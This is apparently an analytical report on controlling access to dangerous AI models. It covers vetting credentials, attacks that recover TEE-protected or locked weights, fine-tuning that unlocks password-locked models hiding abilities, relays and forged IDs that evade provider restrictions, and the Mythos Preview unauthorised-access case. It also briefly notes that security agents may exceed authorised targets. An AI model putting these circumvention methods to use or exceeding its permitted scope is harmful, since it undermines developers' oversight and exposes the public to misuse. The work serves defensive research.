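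OpenAI also tightened its login rules. From 1 June it required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use login methods that resist phishing, in which a fake page tricks someone into revealing their login details. In September it began requiring individual members to have a hardware-backed passkey, a cryptographic credential stored on a physical device that the user plugs in or taps against a phone. Existing members who didn't comply by 1 October could keep using ChatGPT, but only with standard access. Organisations have their own requirements.

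### What each credential proves

Both companies combine several credentials because each one shows something different about the applicant. In May, OpenAI wrote that broader access would require more confidence about who is using a model, what systems they are targeting, and whether they have permission. Most credentials help establish only who the user is.

Both programmes require individuals to have a paid plan. A successful payment shows that someone has a working card and is willing to spend money. Requiring payment makes it more expensive to have many accounts, and may leave a record that helps police find an offender. But the card could be stolen or prepaid, and even if users pay with their own card, the provider can't infer their intentions from it. OpenAI states that buying a plan doesn't guarantee Daybreak access.

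The case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows what happens when payment is the only credential required. In early January 2026, people on the social network X were using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. On 9 January, X limited image requests made through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the images that way and gave X payment details for those who still could. X argued that this would help hold abusers to account. But subscribers could still make the same images, and free users could still turn to the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office objected that X had simply made the creation of unlawful images a premium service. Less than a week later, X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing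 clothing, and applied the rule to subscribers too.

Payment was a poor credential here because paying for X doesn't make someone less likely to abuse a photograph of a classmate, and no group of customers had a legitimate need to make such pictures without consent. Restricting the images themselves was the better remedy. A paywall would work better against something like spam, where the abuser needs thousands of accounts and makes little money from each.

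**A government ID** connects an account to a particular person, especially when the provider compares the document with a live selfie. OpenAI uses a company called Persona for ID checks. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, these checks help OpenAI decide whether an account belongs to a real user who does legitimate security work. The ID can help establish that the user is real, but it doesn't show their profession. It is most useful after something goes wrong, because the provider knows whom it has banned. To return, that person would need somebody else's identity or a convincing forgery, not just a new email address.

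A business registration number shows that a legal entity exists. In many countries, anyone can create one online for a small fee, so the number on its own is weak evidence that an applicant is legitimate. Anthropic's rule that smaller testing firms must be at least a year old stops someone from founding a company and applying immediately, but it doesn't stop a criminal who waits a year or buys an old company that has never traded. The required tester certifications and evidence of recent work are harder to fake, especially together.

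A professional record, such as certificates, published research and credits for reported flaws, shows that someone has the relevant skills and a plausible reason to want the model. It also provides some evidence of character. A researcher who has spent ten years reporting flaws responsibly has repeatedly passed up the chance to exploit them, and has a reputation to lose. Of the credentials in these programmes, a long record comes closest to being evidence of intent, though people can change jobs, run into debt or come under pressure from a government.

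A user's skill can both lower and raise the risk of giving them access. An expert could do much of the work without the model, so access adds less to their abilities than to a novice's. But an expert will also get more out of the model and is better at hiding their actions. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. The model would help a novice more with writing simple ransomware, but an attack on a power grid needs knowledge that few novices have.

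**A hardware key** shows that whoever is logging in has a device registered to the account. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys, explains that a thief can't copy the credential remotely, and that the key checks it is communicating with the real website before it responds. A fake login page therefore fails even if the user falls for it. OpenAI also disables password login and ordinary email recovery on these accounts, because an attacker could otherwise use them to bypass the key. The key makes stolen accounts more expensive to obtain and resell, but it doesn't show whether the user is honest. An approved member could lend the key to a friend or sell it along with the account.

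None of these credentials proves intent, because they show who the user is or what they have done before, not what they will do next. In security testing, they also don't show whether the target's owner has agreed to the test, which often determines whether it is a crime. Anthropic asks some Red Team applicants to confirm that someone approves each test, but that is a promise about the future. A provider could instead ask for proof that each target's owner has agreed. Website owners already place a code on their site to show that they control it when they apply for a security certificate, and a tester's client could do something similar. This would be harder for office networks and downloaded software, and it would add work to every job, but unlike a passport, it would give the provider evidence about the particular attack.

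The credentials still make it harder for banned users to return, discourage people who fear being identified, and reduce the number of users whose activity a provider has to watch closely.

Even an honest user can't guarantee that a model will act as intended. Security models increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and an agent might go beyond the systems its user has permission to test. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry risks from their own behaviour as well as from misuse, and advises customers to run them in isolated environments. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio made a similar point to Infosecurity Magazine, arguing that the most important controls are in the customer's infrastructure, where they can limit what an agent can reach.

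### How many attackers does screening stop?

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a trusted access programme and 20 of them are malicious. The provider rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the legitimate ones. These figures are invented, but they describe fairly effective vetting.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| Turned away | 18 | 499 | 517 |
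| All applicants | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The gate cuts the share of malicious people from 1 in 500 applicants to about 1 in 4,700 members, but it turns away nearly 28 legitimate applicants for each malicious one it stops. Malicious applicants are so rare that wrongly rejecting even a small share of the 9,980 legitimate applicants produces many more rejections than catching most of the 20 malicious ones. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone is dangerous, and providers need to give people a way to correct mistakes.

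If the provider makes the checks stricter, so that they reject 95% of malicious applicants and 10% of legitimate ones, it admits one malicious person instead of two and turns away 998 legitimate people instead of 499. Whether stopping one more attacker justifies 499 more mistaken rejections depends on what that attacker could do. It probably doesn't if the capability is help with analysing malware, but it could well do if the capability is help with attacking systems that move money between banks. This is a good reason to have tiers, with quick checks for the less dangerous capabilities and slow ones for the most dangerous.

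Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which helps both legitimate and malicious applicants. If each decision were independent, only about 25 of the legitimate people in the original example would still lack access after applying twice, but a malicious applicant with a 10% chance each time would have a 52% chance of getting in at least once in seven attempts. Real decisions aren't independent, since a reviewer can look at the earlier application and weak evidence is still weak when it is resubmitted. The danger is greater if the applicant can return under a different name, which is another reason to check IDs.

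The two malicious people who get in are also unlikely to be typical of the 20 who applied. Careless applicants with obvious forgeries are the easiest to reject. Those who pass will tend to have money, patience or a real career in security, and they may be able to do the most harm. Stopping 90% of malicious applicants could therefore prevent much less than 90% of the damage.

The calculation treats each applicant as one person, but a firm approved for Red Team Access can give access to 75 people. If Anthropic approved 1,000 honest firms and each filled its places, 75,000 people would have access. If one in 10,000 of them misused it, there would be seven or eight offenders, none of whom had lied on an application. Anthropic relies on the firms' background checks to keep that number down, and its limit on users matters partly because the checks could miss any additional person who would misuse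 the access.

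## Can a model that users run themselves still be gated?

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its new language model, LLaMA, to researchers, approving applications case by case. CyberScoop reported that in March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and that copies soon spread through file-sharing networks. A Meta spokesperson said the company aimed to share its models with researchers to get their help evaluating the models.

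Meta's gate applied only to the first download. Everyone Meta approved received the whole model and could pass it on. One dishonest user of a gated download can therefore give everybody access, whereas a dishonest user of a hosted model can misuse only their own account. If, for example, a developer approved 1,000 people and each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

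To gate a model that runs on the user's machine, the developer has to hold something back. It can keep part of the model where the user can't read it, or publish all the weights in a form that works fully only with a secret key. Either gate is strong if rebuilding the missing piece would cost an attacker about as much as training a comparable model, because having the rest would then save little. The gate on the chatbot DialoGPT was weak because users could find a substitute for its missing code online.

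### Splitting a model in two

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, multiplies them by its weights and passes the result to the next layer. In a split model, the user's computer holds some of the layers and a protected environment holds the others. Activations travel between the two for every token the model generates.

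A developer can keep part of a model on its own server and let users run the rest. Users then can't run the model without the developer, who can still close their accounts. However, they need a constant connection, and each exchange between their machine and the server adds a delay.

Most research has instead used a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner isn't meant to read. Many phones have one, based on the chip company Arm's TrustZone design. A model protected this way can work offline and keep the user's data on the device. But the developer can't monitor requests, and can cut off a user only if it has built some kind of expiry into the software inside the TEE.

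The simplest design puts the whole model in the TEE. But TEEs have usually had little memory and no access to the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, cite an earlier measurement that running the whole model in a TEE made it up to 50 times slower. Designers therefore tried protecting only a small part of the model and running the rest on the GPU. Zhang and colleagues tested five of these designs, mostly built for models that classify images.

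| Design | Inside the TEE | Outside the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | All earlier layers |
| Serdab | The first four layers | All later layers |
| Magnitude | The 1% of weights with the largest values | The other 99% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers | The other layers, multiplied by a secret number |
| ShadowNet | The simple steps between the layers of weights | The weights themselves, in disguise |

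### What attackers recovered from the exposed part

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read everything outside the TEE, download similar public models and query the protected one a limited number of times. They measured how accurate a copy the attacker could build. Copies made against the five split designs were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made when the TEE held the whole model. With no protection, the copies were 4.24 times as accurate. Splitting the model therefore provided only about 10% to 15% of the benefit of full protection.

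The designs failed because developers trained all of a public model further on private data before deciding which parts to put inside the TEE. The private information had by then spread through every layer, so the parts left outside revealed some of it. The attacker could use the public model to fill in many of the missing parts. Choosing a better split was also difficult, since a setting that protected one model often failed to protect another.

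Disguising the exposed weights is meant to let the GPU do the arithmetic without revealing the originals. In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues tested five such disguises on four language models. All five left traces of the original weights, and the researchers recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy by comparing these traces with public models. The attack worked about as well as it would have with no disguise.

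Some designs also hide the activations that pass between the TEE and the GPU. Suppose the TEE needs the GPU to multiply an activation *x* by weights *W*. It adds a random mask *m* and sends *x* + *m*. The GPU returns *xW* + *mW*, and the TEE subtracts *mW* to get *xW*. But to compute *mW*, the TEE must multiply the mask by the same weights, which is the slow work that the GPU was supposed to do. Designers therefore had the TEE prepare a small set of masks when it starts up and make every later mask by combining them.

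Saini, Jiang and Liu report in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (February 2026) that this shortcut breaks the protection. Reusing secret material is an old mistake in cryptography, because someone who watches enough traffic can work out what the messages have in common. They reported recovering the secrets protecting one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. They also showed that the attack works on models with 405 billion parameters.

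Unlike many earlier attacks, this one doesn't need a public model related to the private one, so a developer couldn't prevent it by training from scratch. It also doesn't require breaking into the TEE, which Saini and colleagues assumed was perfectly secure. The attack takes a few hours of computing, a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a large language model, so these designs clearly fail the test of rebuilding cost.

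Saini and colleagues also got past checks that some designs use to verify that the GPU has done its calculations correctly. A user who can change the calculations unnoticed may be able to change the model's behaviour without recovering its weights, for example by interfering with a filter that runs on the same GPU.

### Better splits and faster full protection

Zhang and colleagues proposed dividing the model before training it on private data. Their system, TEESlice, leaves a public model unchanged on the GPU and adds small private slices, which learn from the private data and stay in the TEE. The exposed part therefore contains only what an attacker could already download. They report that TEESlice protects the private slices as effectively as putting the whole model in the TEE would, with no loss of accuracy and less than a tenth of the computation that earlier splits required.

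TEESlice suits a company that has adapted a public model to its own data. It is less useful to a developer concerned about the general ability of a new model, because the developer has to be willing to give away the part outside the TEE. If that part can already write attack code, hiding the slices won't stop people from using it to do so.

Other researchers tried to choose more carefully what to protect. *TensorShield*, by Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), identifies the groups of weights that would help an attacker most. It gives almost the same protection as shielding every layer and runs 5.85 times faster on average, and up to 25 times. *AegisGuard*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), applies a similar idea to adapters, small sets of weights that a developer adds when fine-tuning a model, and shields only the most sensitive ones. An attacker's copy was about 39% accurate, the same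 as with full shielding, and the system responded two to three times faster than earlier splits.

TensorShield still sends some critical weights to the GPU in disguised form, so its security depends partly on how well they are disguised. *Game of Arrows* proposes a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which resists the attack described in the same paper. On an Intel TEE, ArrowCloak reduced the computing overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with shielding the whole model. There is reason for caution about all these designs, because the designers of earlier versions also thought them secure, and each version failed against an attack its designers hadn't considered.

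A more promising approach is to make full protection faster. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) describes a way to run an entire language model inside TrustZone. On a small test computer, an 8-billion-parameter model took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt using only the main processor. To reduce delays, TZ-LLM lets the TEE temporarily use the device's AI accelerator, and it loads and decrypts later parts of the model while earlier parts are running. Compared with an unprotected version, the first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to appear, and the model then generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

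Given these results, the 50-fold slowdown no longer applies to small models on suitable hardware. An attacker can't exploit the part of TZ-LLM's model outside the TEE because all the weights there are encrypted. The remaining limit is model size, since an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 8 gigabytes of memory even when compressed, and ordinary smartphones have at most 24. Newer chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can protect larger computations, but Saini and colleagues note that these aren't yet widely available.

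None of these studies covers attacks on the TEE itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some TEEs leak information through side channels, such as the time an operation takes, but they don't test for these leaks. Assuming that the TEE is secure is more reasonable for a cloud server than for a phone in the attacker's hands.

Few developers have gone even this far. TZ-LLM cites earlier research showing that most mobile apps leave their models unprotected, and that others encrypt only the file, so an attacker can still read the weights from memory while the model is running.

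### Passwords in the prompt

A developer can also publish all the weights and train the model to behave differently when it receives a secret. *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, M-LOCK, for image classifiers. M-LOCK trains a classifier to give correct answers only if an image contains a secret pattern, such as a few bright pixels in one corner. On handwritten digits, one version was about 98% accurate with the pattern and 9% without it, which is slightly worse than guessing.

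Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used the same idea for language models. They weren't trying to build a gate. They wanted to know whether safety testers could uncover abilities that a model was hiding, so they made models with abilities they had hidden on purpose. They trained a strong model on two sets of examples:

- ordinary prompts, with answers from a much weaker model
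- the same kinds of prompts with a password added, with answers from a strong model

After training, the model performed well with the password and imitated the weak model without it. The researchers then fine-tuned it without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming problems, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovery on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer carried less information.

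Fine-tuning works so well because the weights of a password-locked model still contain everything needed to solve the problem. The model has been trained to solve it only in certain circumstances, and changing that behavior takes far less training than teaching the skill. People can remove learned refusals from open-weight models for much the same reason.

An attacker who wants help with a weapon may not have good examples of the answers they need, but Greenblatt and colleagues found that this is only a partial obstacle. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some locked with different passwords. When the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers, often recovered most of the performance. Fine-tuning was less reliable when many of the examples were wrong or the model couldn't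 imitate them well. A lock might therefore last longer for abilities that no available expert can demonstrate or judge.

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to control access to a model's knowledge, for example by having it discuss medical questions in detail with licensed professionals and refuse everyone else. Authorised users get a key, a string of ten random tokens that they put in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation). The model is trained to prefer a full answer to a medical question when the key is present and a refusal when it is absent. In tests on three Llama models, the models responded correctly at least 99.7% of the time, and their general performance hardly changed.

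Liu and colleagues tried wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and the models refused every time. This isn't surprising, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token keys. But someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model instead of guessing the key, and they didn't test that. Given how little training Greenblatt and colleagues needed, SudoLM's lock would probably fail the test of rebuilding cost.

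Locking a model with a password could work better on a server, where users can't alter the weights. But there the provider can check the user's account instead, so the model doesn't need a password.

### Keys made of weights

If a key in the prompt is too easy to bypass, the developer can use some of the model's own weights as the key instead. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AdaLoc that finds a small set of weights with an unusually large effect on the model's answers and sets them to zero in the distributed version. The key is a list of those weights' positions and original values. An authorised user restores the values, and the model works normally.

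AdaLoc mainly addresses a problem with updates. Under earlier schemes, fine-tuning a locked model could weaken the lock so much that the model worked without the key. The owner then had to create a new lock and send out the whole model again. With AdaLoc, the owner changes only the weights that belong to the key, so authorised users need only the new values, and the model stays locked for everyone else.

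The researchers tested AdaLoc on six vision and language models. On CIFAR-100, a test in which a model sorts pictures into 100 categories, an updated model was 1.02% accurate without the key, about the same as guessing. Under earlier schemes, unauthorised users reached up to 87.01% accuracy.

AdaLoc locks the entire model, which is a drawback for preventing misuse. Anyone who downloads the model without the key gets nothing useful, so the developer might as well keep the weights private. A safeguard for open-weight models would need to lock only the dangerous abilities and leave the harmless ones available.

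### Tiered Language Models

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) introduced Tiered Language Models in an attempt to gate models that users run themselves. The developer publishes all the weights, and anyone can run the model as published. Someone with a secret key can rearrange a small share of the weights to get a second model with additional abilities.

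The key is a permutation, a list of swaps that changes the positions of about 5% of the model's parameters but not their values. Some swaps exchange attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which earlier words matter. The others exchange single neurons between layers. Of the two main models, the one with 180 million parameters has a key of 2 attention-head swaps and 878 neuron swaps. The one with 650 million parameters has a key of 5 attention-head swaps and 2,742 neuron swaps.

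A developer can't add such a key to an ordinary model afterwards, because the model has to learn from the beginning to work in both arrangements of its parameters. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the parameters in Qwen-3-8B, an existing open-weight model, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 74.7% to 50.8%.

**Stage one** uses ordinary public text. Like most language models, the model learns by predicting the next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Training calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss. Call the loss in the public arrangement *L*(public) and the loss in the keyed arrangement *L*(keyed). The two groups of parameters follow different gradients:

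- the 5% that the key moves: gradient of *L*(keyed)
- the other 95%: ½ × gradient of *L*(public) + ½ × gradient of *L*(keyed)

The public arrangement therefore has no influence over the 5%. To predict well, it has to rely on the other 95% and learn to work around the 5%. This prepares it for the next stage, when the 5% will change again.

**Stage two** teaches the private material. The developer freezes the 95% and trains only the 5%, using private data in the keyed arrangement. The public model also contains those parameters, although in different positions, so the training could change its behaviour too. The loss function includes a penalty to prevent this:

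total loss = *L*(keyed, on private data) + β × KL(original public model, current public model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original public model gives a possible next token the probability *p* and the current one gives it *q*, the divergence is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The researchers average it over public text and weight the penalty by β, which they set to 0.1. A higher β keeps the public model more stable but makes it harder for the keyed model to learn.

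#### What the keyed model learned

El Feghali and colleagues tried three kinds of private material as stand-ins for dangerous abilities that their models were too small to have. They trained the larger model on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. Its predictions of Spanish text steadily improved with the key and didn't improve without it, while its English stayed about the same. They also trained it to follow instructions, which raised its win rate on a standard comparison test from about 50% to over 85% with the key and lowered it to about 15% without the key.

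In the clearest test, the researchers invented 400 people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary, and trained the smaller model on their biographies. Salaries were figures such as $83,472, which a model would be very unlikely to guess. The keyed model learned to recall all 400 biographies perfectly, while the public model recalled none.

Training the keyed arrangement adds only about 5% to the computation, because it needs to be trained only once every 20 steps. Training both arrangements at every step would roughly double the computation. The public model also loses a little quality, needing about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary one.

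The method can also support several levels of access. The researchers built a version with three keys, in which the first unlocked German, the second added Turkish, and the third added Spanish. A developer could use the same structure for tiers like those in the trusted access programmes.

#### How well the lock resisted attack

El Feghali and colleagues tested three attacks, all on models that anyone could download and alter. In the first, the attacker fine-tuned the public model on half of the biographies. The model soon learned that half but recalled nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes through the training examples. A model that had never seen any of the biographies did just as well, so the hidden knowledge gave the attacker no advantage.

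They contrast this with the password-locked models, which a few examples could unlock. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills, while this test hid unrelated facts. Learning one invented person's salary doesn't help a model work out another's, whereas solving one programming problem has a lot in common with solving the next. A test closer to misuse would fine-tune the public model on a little Spanish and check whether it learned the language faster than a model with no hidden Spanish. The researchers showed that the public model can't use Spanish, but they didn't report that attack.

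Next, they tested partial keys by applying random portions of the key, with 100 trials at each size. Recall of the biographies stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key, then rose steeply. This is useful because an attacker who has found half of the swaps gets almost no correct answers to confirm it. But the result doesn't show that finding the swaps is hard. The test also counted only correct answers, so it could have missed smaller signs that a partial key was working.

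Finally, they looked for traces of the key in the published weights. After the private training, the parameters that the key moves tended to be smaller than the others. A simple detector could partly identify them, with an F1 score of about 54%. This score combines the share of the right parameters that the detector finds with the share of its choices that are correct, and a perfect detector would score 100%. The detector didn't identify which parameters to swap with each other, which is the larger part of the secret.

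The smaller model's key has so many possible values that writing it down in the most compact form would take about 48,000 bits, while modern encryption commonly uses keys of 128 or 256 bits. However, a large number of possible keys protects only against guessing. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet people solve such ciphers as newspaper puzzles by looking at how often each letter appears. The traces in the weights could conceivably help an attacker in a similar way.

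El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no cryptographic proof and haven't tried several kinds of attack, including a systematic search for the permutation. Even their larger model has less than a tenth of the parameters of the models that run on a personal computer. Bigger models might leak private abilities in ways that small ones don't. Unlike the password locks, Tiered Language Models haven't failed the test of how hard it is to rebuild the private abilities, but nobody yet knows how much work that would take a determined attacker.

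### From protecting property to preventing misuse

Most research on split models and keyed weights is meant to stop people from stealing a company's intellectual property. Many of the methods could also help prevent misuse, but they would have to meet a stricter standard. A company that sells a model can tolerate some piracy as long as most customers pay. If the model can help someone build a weapon, a single successful attack could be a disaster, and the attacker could publish the working model for people who lack the skill to repeat the attack.

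A commercial thief wants a copy that performs nearly as well as the original across all its uses, so a defence that makes the copy noticeably worse may be enough. But someone planning a cyberattack may need only one ability, and may accept a copy that is poor at everything else. A stolen model's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of its potential for misuse. Many of the split designs also rely on the model revealing only a label, such as "cat". A language model returns whole paragraphs, which give an attacker much more to learn from even if the weights are perfectly hidden.

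One exception, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), addresses misuse directly. Its method, GRAM, gives each layer of a model several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared weights learn from only some. Virology knowledge therefore collects in the module, and the developer can remove most of it by taking the module out. An open release could omit the module, and vetted users could use it through a server.

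The researchers tested GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module worked about as well as training a separate model without the sensitive data. It also cost much less, because one training run could replace five. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing modules left larger models further behind normal ones in knowledge of the removed subjects. This is encouraging, though the largest AI models are far bigger than those tested.

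With GRAM, the download doesn't include the module for the removed subject, so an attacker can't unlock it. But an attacker can try to train the model on that subject again. In the experiment, the attacker had about 500,000 tokens of text on the removed subject, whereas each module had been trained on about 40 million. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the ability. For virology, much of that data is in published papers, and 40 million tokens is only 0.25% of the general text that the model was trained on. Rebuilding a module could therefore take far less training than rebuilding the model, unless the module contains something that the attacker can't find elsewhere.

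Some harmful abilities may also be impossible to separate from useful ones. In cybersecurity, for example, putting everything an attacker could use into a separate module would leave the public model worse at ordinary programming. Roland and colleagues list this as a limit of their method. They also don't know whether later training the language model to be an assistant would weaken the separation.

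### Keys that users can pass on

Even if a model's lock can't be broken, someone who has the key can leak it. Suppose the security tester's firm receives the key to a tiered model, and one of her colleagues posts the key online. The weights are already public, so anyone can now use the full model. Releasing a new version with a different key wouldn't lock the copies people already have. Liu and colleagues give the same warning about SudoLM, which uses one fixed key for all authorised users.

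A key is also easier to leak than a model. El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the key to a 100-billion-parameter tiered model could fit into about 266 kilobytes, less than many photographs. They present this as an advantage because it makes keys easy to distribute. Giving each customer a different key might help a developer find out who leaked one, but in the paper's design each key needs its own share of the parameters, so this wouldn't work for thousands of customers. A user could also apply the key and publish the rearranged weights without revealing the key.

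The developer can avoid this only if authorised users can use the key without seeing it. The AdaLoc paper suggests that a TEE could store and release keys. A more ambitious idea is to build the restriction into AI chips. The developer would distribute encrypted weights, which a chip would decrypt internally, running the model only while the chip had a valid licence. If licences expired after a month, say, the developer could cut off a customer by refusing to renew, which would restore one of the main advantages of hosting.

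In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) list model locking and offline licensing among ways to control AI through hardware. They mainly want to let governments halt the training of dangerous models, but the same mechanisms could restrict who runs an existing model. They acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that require changes to chips, are not ready to deploy.

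Licensed chips would make sharing a key much harder, but they would have to resist tampering by owners who can take them apart. A customer who extracted the decrypted weights from one chip could publish them, and the model would then run on any suitable computer without a licence. The developer would also need to decide which customers could have the chips, and would know little about how those customers used the model between renewals.

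## How do people without permission get in?

A credential for a hosted model can leak, as can the key to a downloaded model, but the provider can cancel the credential. The damage depends on how the provider issued it, where the user stored it, what the server checks when someone uses it, and how soon anyone notices the leak. The best-known leak involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability.

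### A contractor's login: the Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

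The forum was a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the fullest account of Bloomberg's reporting, one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials to get in. They reportedly found the model by guessing its web address from the way Anthropic names its other models, with help from data exposed in an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company.

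Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group used Mythos Preview regularly, but for simple tasks such as building websites. SiliconANGLE adds that the group avoided hacking tasks to escape detection. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had affected its own systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment. It didn't confirm who the users were, how they got in or what they did. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have published its findings. The live demonstration is fairly strong evidence that the group had access, but the explanation of how they got it still depends on Bloomberg's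 reporting.

The published accounts also don't establish whether the contractor's employee was allowed to use Mythos Preview. If the employee was allowed to, an authorised person shared a login. Requiring a hardware key or restricting the login to the contractor's own computers would make sharing harder, though the employee could still type in other people's requests on one of those computers. Short-lived keys would have done little to prevent sharing, because an insider can keep getting new ones.

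If the employee was not allowed to use the model, the fault was in authorisation. The server should have refused the request even from someone who knew the address, since addresses are easy to guess. The remedy is to check each account's permission for each model, including inside a vendor's environment. Anthropic would also have to check that its vendors do this, because their mistakes can expose its models.

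In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said a leak was almost inevitable and that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was that a Discord group had done so. Nothing in the reports suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

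### Issue: accounts opened for other people

Most people who use a model without permission want cheaper access to a popular one, or access to one that the provider doesn't offer in their country. Anthropic doesn't sell to China, for example. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic wrote that companies from restricted regions were still getting access, for instance through subsidiaries in other countries. Ant Financial, a Chinese company, reportedly gave its staff Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore business (OODA Loop, *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*).

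To keep firms in unsupported regions from getting access through subsidiaries, Anthropic barred any company more than half owned by such firms, wherever it operates. This works if Anthropic can find out who owns a customer. It doesn't help against a reseller whose customers Anthropic can't see.

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes how these resellers work. A relay, or "transfer station", is a server outside the blocked region with a pool of accounts. The customer sends requests to the relay and pays through a Chinese payment app. The relay forwards each request to Anthropic from one of its accounts and sends back the answer. Anthropic sees the relay's network address and an account that appears to belong to someone in a permitted country. If Anthropic bans the account, the relay switches to another.

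Few people run every part of the business. Some open accounts in bulk or supply foreign phone numbers for sign-up checks, while others run the relays or resell access they buy from relay operators. The operators keep prices low by collecting free trial credits and splitting one flat-rate subscription among several customers. Some accounts are opened with stolen payment cards, though Qian couldn't establish how many. Relay operators can see everything that passes through their relays, and may sell the conversations to companies training other models.

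Much of what outsiders know about the size of this market comes from Matt Lenhard's *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, published on the website Vectoral in July 2026. Lenhard found price-comparison sites, affiliate schemes and a daily lottery for API keys. The ten busiest relays Lenhard tracked had a combined 3.6 million website visits a month, a figure that doesn't measure the number of people or of requests to a model. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60), or roughly two cents on the dollar. Lenhard's figure of 13 cents seems to treat yuan as dollars. Willison (2026), a programmer who publicised the study, notes that its main source was a single thread on a Chinese-language forum, so it is better evidence of how the trade works than of its overall size.

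Smaller resellers advertise in English. *Free tokens for sale*, by the identity-management company Okta, examines one that charged 5% to 15% of the official price and said openly that it pooled accounts with free cloud credits. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 872 active users.

Relay customers include many people with no harmful purpose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 relay services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed journals or conferences. Individuals who gave no clear information about their identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

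Customers don't always get the model they pay for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested 24 models offered by three relay services, using questions whose answers help identify which model wrote them. Eleven failed. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the relays. Poor service could explain some of the difference, but some answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Fewer people are therefore reaching restricted models through relays than the relays' popularity suggests.

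One countermeasure is to check identity when someone opens an account. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some customers for a government photo ID and a live picture of themselves, as Osawa reported in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*. Qian writes that account suppliers respond with forged documents or recruit real people in poorer countries to complete the check. Qian bases the recruitment claim on informal conversations, desk research and an earlier black market in iris scans for the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin. This evidence shows that recruitment is feasible, but not how often it gets past Anthropic's checks.

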